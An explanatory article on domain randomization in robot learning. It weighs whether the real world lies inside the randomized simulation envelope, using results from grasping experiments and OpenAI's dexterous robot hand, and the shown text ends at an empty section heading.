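# Domain randomization and the argument that reality lies inside the simulated envelope

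## What does domain randomization claim about the real world?

Domain randomization is a method for preparing a robot's control program in simulation. Engineers can rarely build a simulator that matches a real robot exactly, so they randomly vary the simulated physics and appearance, train or test the program across all the versions, and then run it on the real robot. The argument for the method is that a program that works in thousands of different simulated worlds should also work in the real one, because the real world is, in some sense, another of those versions. How far the argument holds depends on what that sense is. The method is widely used, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists dexterous hands, four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing among its successes.

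A useful running example comes from *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), in which a team at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block on its palm to a target orientation. They did all the training in a simulator, a program that calculates, in small time steps, how the hand and the block move when the motors receive a given command. The training produced a policy, a learned program that turns observations (here the positions of the fingertips and the pose of the block) into actions (here changes to the joint angles, about twelve times a second). An episode is one attempt from start to finish. The OpenAI team set a new target after every success and continued until the block fell. To simplify the arithmetic below, an episode counts as a failure if the hand drops the block before reaching its first target, and the failure rate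 is the chance of that.

The team trained the policy in simulation because deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, needs millions of samples, far more than the team could collect on a physical hand. Their 384 worker machines generated about two years of simulated experience every hour.

The simulated hand differs from the real one. Tendons drive the real fingers, while the simulator applies torque directly at the joints. Real surfaces deform slightly on contact, while the simulated ones are perfectly rigid. Such differences and the loss of performance they cause make up the reality gap, though Aljalbout and colleagues separate the two and call the loss the performance gap. A policy trained in a single simulator can easily come to depend on quirks the real system lacks.

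### The basic procedure

An engineer starts by deciding what to vary. Write ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the simulator parameters, the list of numbers that fixes one simulated environment: the weight of the block, the friction of its surface, the delay before a motor responds, the colour of the lighting. Each number then needs a range and a rule for drawing from it. The ranges and rules together form the randomization distribution, p. Both symbols follow the review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*. For the physics of the hand, the OpenAI team chose these:

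| Simulator parameter | How the simulator draws it |
|---|---|
| Dimensions of the object | 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal value |
| Masses of the object and the hand's links | 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal |
| Joint damping | 0.3 to 3 times nominal, on a logarithmic scale |
| Actuator force gains | 0.75 to 1.5 times nominal, on a logarithmic scale |
| Joint limits | nominal plus normal noise, N(0, 0.15) rad |
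| Gravity, each coordinate | nominal plus normal noise, N(0, 0.4) m/s² |

Many of the nominal values came from calibration against the real hand. Camera positions, lighting, materials and textures also varied for the separate network that located the block in camera images.

Training runs in a loop. At the start of each episode the simulator draws a fresh ξ from p and keeps its physical parameters until the episode ends, so that for the length of one attempt the block has one weight and one friction. The policy acts, and the training algorithm scores the result. For the hand, rotation toward the target earned points, reaching it earned 5 more, and a drop cost 20. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise its score. What it raises is the average over all the environments, which Muratore and colleagues write as

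J(θ) = E_{ξ∼p}[ J(θ, ξ) ]

Here θ denotes the policy's adjustable numbers, J(θ, ξ) its expected score in environment ξ, and E_{ξ∼p} the average over draws of ξ from p. After training, the policy runs on the real robot unchanged, which is usually called zero-shot transfer.

Failure rates have the same structure. Let F(ξ) be the chance that a given policy fails an episode in environment ξ. Its average failure rate is E_{ξ∼p}[F(ξ)], which we can estimate in simulation by running many episodes and counting failures. Its real failure rate is its chance of failing an episode on the real system, which we can estimate directly only by running the robot.

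The randomized family is the set of all environments that p can produce, each weighted by how likely p is to produce it. The envelope is the same set without the weights. Gravity in the table shows why the difference matters. Its noise is normal and so has no upper limit, which means the envelope includes environments where the hand works under ten times the Earth's gravity. But p gives these environments so little weight that no training run will ever sample one.

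Muratore and colleagues report that drawing the physics parameters once per episode is the most common scheme, but that it has no rigorous theoretical justification. There are practical reasons for it, though. For example, if the sizes of simulated cubes in a stack changed at every time step, neighbouring cubes would lose contact or intersect, and the stack would jitter for no physical reason. This problem doesn't apply to sensor noise, and the OpenAI team varied part of it from step to step.

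### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than deep learning. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey at the University of Sussex tested whether controllers evolved in a carefully validated simulation, with the right treatment of noise, would also work on a real two-wheeled robot. The behaviour carried over, especially when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. Jakobi's *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (1997) set out sufficient conditions for transfer. Muratore and colleagues quote its claim that "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" the simulations are, provided that controllers have evolved to be reliably fit in them.

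That early work added noise to sensors and motors. Later researchers varied the parameters of the simulator itself. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, varied appearance. They trained a drone to avoid collisions in simulated hallways with random textures, lights and furniture, some of it realistic and some not, and then flew a real quadrotor through buildings at Berkeley. Their explanation makes two claims that differ in an important way, but joins them with "that is", as if the second restated the first. The first is that a policy which has to handle more variation than real hallways contain will also handle real hallways, even if these differ systematically from the renderings. The second is that wider variation makes it more likely that properties of the real world lie "somewhere in the set of all possible scenes".

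The best-known formulation came a year later, when Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that, with enough variability in the simulator, the real world "may appear to the model as ...". Their model was an object detector, not yet a policy. After training only on images with random, deliberately unrealistic textures, it located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 cm on average. They set out to test the hypothesis that if the simulation varies enough, models trained in it will generalize to the real world with no additional training. The quoted statement offers a reason why this would happen, but an experiment can confirm that models generalize without establishing that reason.

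In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to physics. They note that Antonova and colleagues had already randomized friction and delay for a robot that pivots an object in its gripper. In the 2017 work, a robot arm pushed a puck across a table to a target. The team varied 95 parameters in the simulator. The mass of each link of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its default, and the damping of each joint from a fifth to twenty times. They did little calibration, and when they sent the same target trajectory to the simulated and the real arm, the joints moved quite differently.

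### Three readings of one sentence

Calling the real world "just another variation" can mean that it lies somewhere in the simulated envelope, that it is a typical member of the randomized family, or only that a policy trained on enough variety will treat it like the simulated variations. These claims support very different conclusions, but people switch between them, often within a paragraph.

On the membership reading, some setting ξ* of the simulator parameters reproduces the real system. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) requires p to give the real world's parameters a probability above zero. Any single exact value in a continuous range has probability zero, so a footnote instead requires p to give positive weight to a region around the real parameters in which any policy's performance hardly changes. If membership holds, the real failure rate is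 F(ξ*), and success in every environment of the envelope is sufficient for success in reality, as Leibovich and colleagues rightly say. But a round of tests can only sample the envelope, and membership holds whether the region around ξ* has a weight of one in ten or one in a billion.

The typical-draw reading treats the real robot, ξ*, as a random draw from the randomized family p. If that is right, the average failure rate is also the expected value of the real failure rate, and a real rate far above the average is unlikely. Some of the theory in the field starts from this assumption. Muratore and colleagues describe the simulation optimization bias, a measure of how well a policy carries over from its training environments to a different one "originating from the same distribution". The bias is always optimistic, and on average it shrinks as the number of training environments grows. This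 result applies to the real robot only if the robot also comes from that distribution.

An engineer chose the distribution p, so treating the real robot as a draw from it needs some justification. If a factory makes many robot hands, and p matches the measured spread of friction and mass among them, then each new hand is a draw from p, at least in those respects. Muratore and colleagues mention a Bayesian justification, in which p represents uncertainty about the real system. The average failure rate over p is then the rate the designer should expect, and it is only as good as the designer's beliefs. A range widened for robustness, beyond what the designer believes about the robot, doesn't represent that uncertainty.

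Careful calibration does not make reality typical either. Suppose that Peng and colleagues' real arm had sat near the middle of all 95 of their ranges. If the simulator draws the 95 values independently, the chance that none of them lands in the outermost tenth of its distribution is 0.9^95, or about 1 in 22,000. Nearly every simulated arm therefore has several extreme values, nine or ten on average, while the real arm would have none. This probably favours the engineer, since a middling arm ought to be easier to control than one with several extreme values, but that judgement rests on intuition about arms and nothing in p supports it.

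The robustness reading does not require any ξ* to exist. If none does, the real failure rate is not F(ξ) for any ξ, and the claim is that it will be low whenever F(ξ) is low across a varied enough family. If this is true, policies can transfer despite structural error, meaning differences between simulator and reality that no setting of the parameters removes. Explaining transfer to the OpenAI hand requires a claim of this kind. Andrychowicz and colleagues call tendons and soft contact difficult or impossible to model in a rigid-body simulator, so no choice of friction or mass turns their simulated hand into the real one. They added small random forces to the block to stand in for physics that the simulator left out.

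Some of the early evidence suggests that robustness better describes what happens. Sadeghi and Levine trained several networks to recognise free space in an image and tested them on 620 real photographs of hallways. The network trained on random textures beat the one trained on a realistic reconstruction of a hallway from one of the test buildings. If closeness to reality were what counted, the realistic version should have won. The comparison isn't clean, because the random version used nine hallways and the realistic one used only one, but a network trained on nine hallways with fixed textures also did worse than the random version. Peng and colleagues taped a packet of chips under the real puck, which changed how it slid in ways the simulator didn't model. The policy succeeded about as often with the chips (91%) as without them (89%).

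There is no way to know in advance where a policy's robustness ends. Sadeghi and Levine's drone climbed a real staircase until it reached the altitude limit they had set for safety, but the same policy flew into a glass door that reflected the corridor behind it. Neither structure had appeared in training, and nothing in ξ, p or F(ξ) identifies the staircase as safe and the door as dangerous.

Current usage still mixes the robustness and membership readings. Aljalbout and colleagues give the robustness reading when they write that exact replication of the real world is neither achievable nor necessary, since a policy may be robust to the differences. Later in the same survey, they give the membership reading when they explain domain randomization, saying that the policy should handle many parameter settings, including the ones that represent the real world.

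### What an average permits

Suppose that membership holds, and that a very long run of simulated episodes puts the hand's average failure rate at 0.1%. The real hand could still drop the block every time. For example, suppose that environments combining a slippery block with weak motors make up one thousandth of the family by weight, and that the policy fails in every episode there but never fails anywhere else. The average failure rate is then 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001, which matches the measured figure. If ξ* is one of those environments, the real failure rate is 100%, even though the average was measured correctly.

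Such pockets do occur in practice. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) trained policies to land a simulated spacecraft whose main engine strength varied between 8 and 20, with a default of 13. A policy trained on uniform draws from the whole range still failed at the weak end. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did much better there, so the task was hard but possible. Strengths from 8 to 11 make up a quarter of the uniform draws, so they were not rare in training, but optimizing the average over the whole range still allowed the policy to fail at the weak end.

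Markov's inequality states how much room an average leaves. For any quantity that is never negative, the share of cases in which it reaches a level a is at most its average divided by a:

P_{ξ∼p}( F(ξ) ≥ a ) ≤ E_{ξ∼p}[F(ξ)] / a

Environments with a failure rate of at least a contribute at least a times their combined weight to the average failure rate. The other environments cannot contribute less than zero, so the combined weight is at most the average divided by a. If the average is 0.001, at most 1% of environments, weighted by p, can have a failure rate of 10% or more. At most 0.2% can fail at least half the time, and at most 0.1% can always fail, which is the size of the pocket in the example.

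These are all percentages of draws from p. Under the typical-draw reading, they apply to the real hand and give at least a 99% chance that its failure rate is below 10%. That bound is useful, though much weaker than 0.1%. If we assume only that the real hand lies in the envelope, the percentages don't apply to it, because it is a single environment and nothing connects its place in the envelope with the weights in p.

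Peng and colleagues trained one policy without randomization and tested it in randomized simulators, where it succeeded in 51% of episodes. On the real arm, it failed all ten trials. These results are compatible because a policy with an average failure rate of 49% could fail every time in up to 49% of environments, and the real arm may have behaved like one of those.

### Policies with memory

So far we have treated F(ξ) as a fixed property of a policy. A policy without memory is roughly a compromise, one way of moving the fingers that is tolerable for both heavy and light blocks. It acts on only the current state, so it takes the same action in two environments whenever they look the same at that instant.

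A policy with memory can do better, because the physics stays fixed during an episode. Andrychowicz and colleagues reason that the policy can infer from the first few moments of contact how heavy the block is or how fast a finger moves, and then adapt. They used a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past observations from one step to the next. Peng and colleagues call the effect implicit system identification. System identification normally means measuring a machine to find its parameters, and an earlier method by Yu and colleagues did this explicitly, with one module that estimated the parameters during operation and a policy that took the estimates as input. That approach requires someone to choose which parameters to estimate, and so to assume that the real system has that structure. A recurrent policy doesn't require this choice, because training shapes its summary to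 improve the score.

Peng and colleagues compared policies with and without memory on the puck:

| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with randomization | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as input, with randomization | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, with randomization | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, no randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

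The trials are few, so the gap between 89% and 70% could be partly due to luck. Still, the ordering is what one would expect if adaptation helps.

A policy without memory needs a single behaviour that suits every environment to keep F(ξ) low across the envelope, and such a behaviour may not exist when the ranges are wide. Memory lets the policy in effect contain many behaviours and select among them, so F(ξ) can be low even in environments that call for opposite treatment. If ξ* lies in the envelope, the policy may recognise it, or something near it, within the episode. Membership in the envelope also matters less, because a real hand that matches no simulated setting exactly may still produce early observations close enough to those of some simulated hand to trigger a workable behaviour.

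A real environment outside the envelope may equally produce observations unlike any in training. The policy's summary of those observations then takes on values that training never shaped, and its behavior becomes unpredictable. Even inside the envelope, the policy has to avoid failure long enough to identify which environment it is in, and a block that slips off the palm in the first half second gives it no useful information.

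### Claims about training and claims about testing

People use the same randomized family for two jobs, and what they need to be true of the real world differs.

Engineers who use domain randomization for training claim that the resulting policy will work. An engineer who wants a robot hand to turn blocks can vary the simulator in any way that helps, including ways that correspond to nothing real, such as Tobin and colleagues' checkerboard tables. The method succeeds if the hand then turns blocks, whether or not any simulated environment resembled the laboratory. The robustness reading is enough to motivate this use, and engineers can test the claim by running the robot.

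In testing, the engineer freezes the policy, runs it in fresh draws from p, counts the failures and forecasts that the measured rate, or at least some bound derived from it, will hold in reality. Robustness can't support this forecast because it attaches no number to the real system. Membership can't support it either unless F(ξ) is low everywhere, as the pocket example shows. Of the three readings, only the typical-draw reading justifies going from the average to an expected real rate. Less ambitious uses of a test require weaker assumptions. Leibovich and colleagues, for example, run each policy on simulated environments held out of training, but they use the score to rank policies against one another and combine it with a check on how unusual real camera images look compared with the training images.

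The puck results in the table support the two claims to different degrees. Randomized training helped both the recurrent policy and the one with an eight-step history, as the zero in the bottom row shows. The recurrent policy's failure rate was 9% in simulation and 11% in reality, so the simulated rate was a close forecast. For the policy with the eight-step history, the real failure rate was more than double the simulated one, 30% compared with 13%, even though the two policies' simulated scores were only four points apart.

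Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as the absolute difference between a policy's expected performance in simulation and in reality, and they say transfer aims to make that difference small. Taken literally, this means a robot hand that drops the block every time in both places has a gap of zero. Its policy would fully satisfy the testing claim but be useless for the training claim. Presumably nobody intends that, but it shows that predicting a policy's performance accurately is different from producing a good policy.

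The measured failure rate also depends on p, which is a problem only for testing. The lander policy that fails with weak engines has a higher average failure rate over engine strengths from 8 to 11 than over strengths from 8 to 20. An engineer can switch between these ranges by editing one line of a configuration file, which changes the measured failure rate without changing the policy or the strength of the real engine.

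## What have the grasping experiments shown?

Grasping is a convenient way to test domain randomization because an attempt takes seconds and the robot either lifts the object or it doesn't. Most of the experiments vary what the robot sees more than how objects move, so they mainly test the visual side of the argument.

### Finding an object on a table

Tobin and colleagues trained their object detector on simulated images. Each image showed the target on a table with up to ten distractors, which are other objects the network has to ignore. The simulator gave every surface, from the floor to the robot, a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern. It also varied the lights and moved the camera within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box around a rough guess at the real viewpoint. Because the target's colour was also random, the network could identify it only by its shape and size.

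The test used 480 webcam photographs, 60 for each of eight geometric shapes. Averaged over the shapes, the error was 1.0 cm when the object stood alone, 1.2 cm among distractors and 1.6 cm when something partly hid it. For the partly hidden tetrahedron, the mean error was 3.2 cm with a spread of 5.8 cm, so the detector must have been far off on a few photographs. The team reported the best of several networks and didn't say how they picked it. If they picked it by its error on these same photographs, the reported errors are slightly too low.

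On simulated training images the error was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm. Tobin and colleagues call the difference overfitting, which could mean that the detector had memorised details of its training scenes. It would then also do worse on new simulated scenes drawn from the same distribution p. Alternatively, the real photographs may lie outside the randomized family, in which case the detector would do worse only on real scenes. The error on new simulated scenes would largely show which explanation is right. The team say in a footnote that they held out some simulated data to guard against ordinary overfitting, but they don't report the error on it, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

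If the check found no problem, as the footnote implies, memorisation is the weaker explanation. The effect of extra training data also suggests this, because error on the real photographs stopped falling at around 50,000 training images. If memorisation were still causing the error, new scenes should have kept reducing it.

Even so, reality may have been inside the envelope. All 480 photographs came from one camera position, so they are close to a single draw of several simulator parameters, repeated 480 times. The error can average 0.4 cm over p and still be 1.3 cm throughout one particular simulated room.

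The team also removed one kind of variation at a time, training each detector on 20,000 images. These are the errors on real photographs, in centimetres:

| Training | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Camera fixed | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

For the bottom row, the researchers removed clutter from the simulated scenes, so we know that the cluttered photographs fall outside the simulated family. The error on those photographs is three to four times as large, while the error for an object standing alone barely changes. Accuracy also fell sharply when the simulator had fewer than 1,000 random texturings.

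Finally, the team connected two of their most accurate detectors to a Fetch robot. Only the detectors were learned; standard motion-planning software controlled the reaching. The robot picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts (95% confidence interval 83% to 99%). With a detector for a can of Spam, it succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts among groceries absent from the detector's training data (55% to nearly 100%).

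### Random shapes in place of real ones

In *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping*, Tobin, Biewald and colleagues (2017) randomized the objects themselves. They cut more than 40,000 models from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models of everyday objects, into over 400,000 convex pieces and joined up to 15 random pieces to make each new object. These didn't resemble household items, although the pieces came from realistic models and the team matched the overall sizes to real objects. One network proposed 20 grasps for each object, and a second chose among them using a close-up image from the gripper's camera.

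In simulation, the system trained only on random shapes lifted household objects from a standard set called YCB on the first attempt 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a system trained on whole ShapeNet models. On new random shapes, the success rates were 84% for the system trained on random shapes and 71% for the other. The system trained on random shapes therefore failed on 16% of new samples from its own family but only 8% of household objects. Anyone who had treated the household objects as typical draws from p would have predicted twice as many failures as occurred.

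On a physical Fetch robot, the system grasped 24 of 30 household objects, or 80%, with a confidence interval of 61% to 92%. The robot ran a simpler version of the system, which used one overhead depth image and executed the most likely grasp. The relevant comparison is the 89% this version scored in simulation, since the 92% simulation score came from the more complex version. Because 89% lies inside the interval, 30 trials are too few to show whether performance differed between simulation and the robot.

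The failures are more informative. One was with a clear plastic lid, probably because the depth camera gives poor readings on translucent objects. Another was with a hammer, and looks like structural error, because the simulator gave each object a uniform density.

Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues at Google found a much larger gap between simulation and reality in *Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping* (2017). They used an ordinary colour camera looking over the robot's shoulder into a cluttered bin. They tested each system with 612 real grasps on 36 unfamiliar objects, far more grasps than any other study discussed here. Their simulated robots succeeded in 70% to 90% of attempts. With no labelled real data, a network trained on unrandomized simulation succeeded in 24% of real grasps, and one trained on randomized simulation in 36%.

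Randomization helped, but most of the gap remained. The team closed much of it with GraspGAN, a network that alters simulated images to look like real photographs. Training on the altered images raised the success rate on real grasps to 63%. The simulated physics had not changed, so a large part of the shortfall must have come from appearance, which random colours and lighting should have taken care of. However, GraspGAN needed about nine million unlabelled real images.

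When the team had labelled real data as well, adding simulation helped most where that data was scarce:

| Share of the labelled real data | Real data only | Plus plain simulation | Plus randomized simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 40% | 51% |
| 10% | 63% | 65% | 73% |
| All 9.4 million images | 68% | 74% | 76% |

The last column overstates the effect of randomization. In those runs, the team also normalized simulated and real images separately inside the network, which they didn't do for plain simulation, so the column reflects the combined effect of both changes.

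Bousmalis and colleagues also compared random shapes with realistic ones. Their random shapes were made of rectangular blocks stuck together. With 10% of the real data, these shapes gave 72% to 75% success in real grasping, compared with 69% to 70% for ShapeNet models. The blocks did better under all four randomization settings, but only two of the four differences (about 5 and 6 points) are larger than chance would usually produce.

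They didn't test why. A plausible reason is that a two-fingered gripper needs only a pair of opposing surfaces to close on, whatever the object, and piles of blocks offer a great variety of these. The ShapeNet models were also less realistic than they might seem, since they included furniture and vehicles shrunk to between 12 and 23 cm, while the real test objects measured 4 to 20 cm. The advantage of random shapes probably depends on having many of them, since realistic shapes gave clearly better results in the experiments by Tobin, Biewald and colleagues when the training set was small.

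### Which real scenes broke the models

Alghonaim and Johns (2020), in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, went back to the simpler task of finding an object's position and orientation from one image. They took 110 real photographs of each of four target objects, with varied backgrounds and unfamiliar clutter such as cups, books and candles. Networks trained with both random textures and random distractors did best and handled most of these conditions. They failed when a distractor had the same colour as the target, the clutter was extreme, or the scene was dark.

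The colour failure probably came from the training setup. Alghonaim and Johns kept the target's colour within 10% of their estimate of the real one, so colour was a reliable cue in every training image, but it stopped being reliable when a second object of that colour was present. Tobin and colleagues trained their detector with the target in every colour, and it could pick out objects close to others of the same colour.

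It is harder to tell whether the dark scenes lie inside the envelope. The simulated light intensity went down to zero, so darkness alone doesn't put a photograph outside it. The failures may have occurred because dark scenes were too rare in training, or because real cameras do something in the dark that the renderer doesn't reproduce. Alghonaim and Johns show examples of the failures but don't count them, and examples aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

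They also tested the effect of rendering quality by training on eight levels of realism in scenes with a known background. The average real error across the image plane fell from 4.4 cm at the crudest level to 0.5 cm at the finest. Most of the gain came from turning on directional lights, and shadows and smoother edges added the rest. This is consistent with the success of checkerboard tables, because shading and shadows carry information about where an object is and how it is turned, while the pattern on the table carries none. *SynthICL* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a robot policy that imitates demonstrations. Switching to a more realistic renderer raised the policy's average real success by 14%.

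### Policies trained on synthetic data since 2025

Recent systems are much larger. *GraspVLA* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Its developers trained the model on a billion simulated frames with photorealistic rendering and extensive randomization. The action data were entirely synthetic, but according to the survey *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (2026), the developers also trained the model on internet-scale semantic data.

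*MolmoB0T* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison of simulated and real results. A team at the research institute Ai2 generated 1.7 million simulated demonstrations in about 94,000 indoor environments, randomizing lighting, textures, friction, inertia and camera position. The resulting policy put the right object in the right container in 79% of 120 real trials. π0.5, a leading policy trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, succeeded in 39% of the same trials.

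The Ai2 policy did worse in simulation than on the real robot. On the closest simulated task, it succeeded at some point in 66% of 1,000 episodes, and in 58% the object was still in place at the end. The simulated task had more varied objects and houses than the real one, and it gave the robot 40 seconds instead of about 60. π0.5 also scored far lower in simulation, at 12%, which suggests that the simulated tasks are harder.

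By contrast, a specialist door-opening policy opened 78% of simulated doors but 2 of 9 real ones. The team say that hardware faults hampered the real trials.

The intervals in the table below are 95% exact binomial intervals, which treat every attempt as independent. Attempts share robots, rooms and objects, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The simulated figure for Bousmalis and colleagues describes their simulated robots in general, not the exact networks they tested.

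| System | Simulated success | Real success | Real trials | Interval for the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobin, Biewald and colleagues, random shapes | 89% | 80% | 30 | 61–92% |
| Bousmalis and colleagues, no randomization | 70–90% | 24% | 612 | 20–27% |
| Bousmalis and colleagues, randomized | 70–90% | 36% | 612 | 32–40% |
| *MolmoB0T*, pick and place | 58–66% | 79% | 120 | 71–86% |
| *MolmoB0T*, door opening | 78% | 22% | 9 | 3–60% |

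The real grasp success rate is sometimes far below the simulated rate and sometimes above it, and an engineer could not have predicted which from the randomization alone.

Other recent results vary just as widely. In *HuG* (2026), a humanoid robot's real grasping success rose from 9% to 89% (confidence interval 82% to 94%) as its synthetic training set grew from 5,000 to 400,000 trajectories, then levelled off. Each size was tested in 120 trials. The team supplied correct information about the objects, so the trials did not test the robot's vision. *DexGrasp-Zero* (2026) reports success rates of 72% to 88% for a simulation-trained policy on three multi-fingered hands, with 50 trials on each. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), a policy trained with broad randomization and about 800 synthetic demonstrations per task succeeded in 35% of 40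 real trials over four tasks (confidence interval 21% to 52%).

The Ai2 team's follow-up experiments only partly support the claim in their abstract that variety produced the good results. More demonstrations helped. More classes of object helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the robot, and more environments made little difference. Each measurement on the real robot rests on 30 trials, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The team suspect that the policy's vision component had already learned to cope with visual variety. It came from a model pretrained on a large collection of images and text, and the team froze it during robot training so that it wouldn't adapt to quirks of the simulator. If they are right, some of the credit belongs to the pretraining and not to the randomized simulator. The 2017 detector is clearer evidence of what simulation contributes, because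 with enough simulated images it worked nearly as well from random initial weights as from pretrained ones.

### Why unrealistic variety can work

A network in training learns to use whatever helps it predict the answer. If the table is always brown, the network may use brown to help find the edge of an object. If the table's colour changes at random from image to image, colour doesn't help locate the object, and training pushes the network towards cues that hold in every image, such as outline and shading. A real photograph contains those cues too, and because the network has learned to disregard the table's surface, it doesn't need to have seen the real table's wood grain.

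Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, use causal inference to treat each randomization as an intervention, a deliberate change to one variable that reveals whether the outcome depends on it. They argue that the changes needn't be realistic but must cover the dimensions that vary in the real world. In support, they prove that if the reward depends linearly on the state variables, with Gaussian noise, and training intervenes on all of those variables, the data are enough to identify which of them cause the reward.

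Those are strong conditions, since few robot tasks are linear and an engineer can only intervene on variables she has thought of. There is also little real-world evidence. A robot arm touched its target in 8 of 10 trials when its training included a term that rewards ignoring irrelevant changes, and in 5 of 10 without that term, but the difference could easily be luck.

Still, the account fits several of the failures above. Translucency, uneven density and a second object of the target's colour all involve properties that training had varied little or not at all. The account also explains why some variation hurts performance. In *SynthICL*, versions that didn't restrict the simulated gripper to workable grasp poses had real-world success rates of only 9% and 11%. The gripper's position is part of the task, so a policy can't learn to ignore it.

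This fits the robustness reading and gives no support to the membership reading, which is false for the 2017 detector. The simulator could paint surfaces with flat colours, gradients and checks, but no setting would produce the actual photographs, which show tape and loose wires on the floor. If a simulated scene counts as equivalent to a photograph whenever the detector does equally well on both, membership only restates the success it was supposed to explain.

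Bayes' rule makes the point more general. Write M for membership and S for successful transfer:

P(M | S) / P(not M | S) = [ P(S | M) / P(S | not M) ] × [ P(M) / P(not M) ]

Successful transfer is evidence that reality lies inside the simulated envelope only to the extent that transfer would be less likely if reality lay outside it. Suppose transfer succeeds 90% of the time when reality is inside the envelope and 80% of the time when it is outside. Someone who was 50% confident that reality is inside should then move to about 53% after seeing one success. These numbers are invented, but transfer from simulated checkerboard tables and piles of blocks is a reason to think that, for vision, the probability of success can be high even when reality lies outside the envelope.

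It may be lower for physics. A policy can ignore a block's colour because the right grasp doesn't depend on it, but the right grip force depends on the block's weight and friction, so a policy can't become robust to them the same way.

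## Did robot hands meet reality as one more sample?

A robot hand turning a block has to cope with weight and friction at every moment, so it tests the physical side of the argument, which the grasping experiments mostly did not. OpenAI's 2018 study is still a good place to start because Andrychowicz and colleagues published the score of every physical run as well as the averages.

### Scores in simulation and on the robot

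A run's score was the number of target orientations the hand reached in a row, each called a rotation. A run ended when the hand dropped the object, took more than 80 seconds to reach a target, or completed 50 rotations. For each set-up, the team did 100 runs in simulation and ten on the physical hand.

| Set-up | Simulated mean | Simulated median | Physical mean | Physical median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
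| Block, tracked by motion capture | 43.4 | 50 | 18.8 | 13 |
| Block, motion capture, wrist joint locked | 44.2 | 50 | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| Block, located by ordinary cameras | 30.0 | 33 | 15.2 | 11.5 |
| Octagonal prism, motion capture | 29.0 | 30 | 7.8 | 5 |

The real hand did worse than the simulated one in every row. The score fell most for the prism, to 27% of its simulated value, compared with 43% for the block, which the team had designed the randomization for. They also tried a sphere but never got more than a few consecutive rotations, perhaps because they hadn't randomized anything to do with rolling.

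The cap of 50 makes the gap look smaller than it is. Since no score can exceed 50, a median of 50 across 100 simulated runs means that at least 51 of them reached the cap. Counting each target as one attempt avoids this problem. In its ten physical runs with the block, the hand reached 188 targets and failed nine times, which is 4.6% of 197 attempts. In simulation it reached 4,340 targets and failed at most 49 times, or at most 1.1% of attempts. So the real hand was at least four times as likely as the simulated one to fail at any given target.

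The actual difference may be even larger. An appendix to the study gives a limit of 8 seconds per target for simulated episodes, a tenth of the limit for the physical runs. If the team applied the shorter limit when scoring the simulated runs, the simulated hand did better despite having less time per target.

The ten physical scores were 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4 and 1. None is zero, so no run failed in the earlier sense of a drop before the first target. Ten runs are too few to show much about rare failures, since even if the true failure rate were 26%, all ten would avoid failure about one time in twenty.

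### What randomization and memory contributed

The team also trained policies with parts of the randomization removed and ran them all on the same robot. They interleaved the runs so that a slow change in the hand would affect every policy about equally. Each row below covers ten physical runs.

| Training environment | Mean | Median | Runs that reached no target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 18.8 | 13 | 0 |
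| No observation noise | 15.1 | 8.5 | 0 |
| No physics randomization | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |
| No added physical effects | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| No randomization | 1.1 | 0 | 6 |

The "added physical effects" roughly imitate things the basic simulator leaves out, such as slack in the tendons and delayed motor commands. Removing them hurt performance as much as holding all the masses and frictions constant. The effect of observation noise could easily be luck, although noise seemed to matter more when cameras located the block (a median of 11.5 with noise and 3.5 without).

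This is strong evidence for the training claim. It is also a reason for caution about simulated scores. The policy trained without randomization learned the task well in its own simulator after about 3 years of simulated experience, while a policy in the fully randomized simulator needed about 100 years to reach the same level. On the robot, the policy trained without randomization usually failed to reach a single target.

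Memory mattered about as much as randomizing the physics did. A policy with a recurrent network had a median of 13 on the physical robot, while two versions without memory had medians of 3.5 and 3. The team collected these results at different times, so changes in the robot may explain part of the difference, but the policies without memory also often got stuck and ran out of time. In simulation, a policy without memory learned the task as well as one with memory when nothing was randomized, and did worse only when the physics varied from one episode to the next.

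The team also found direct evidence that the recurrent policy picks up information about its environment. After five seconds of simulated handling, they could predict from the network's internal state whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. The real hand sometimes dropped the block shortly after a run began, and the team suggest that the policy may have misidentified something about its environment.

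### Two policies that looked the same in simulation

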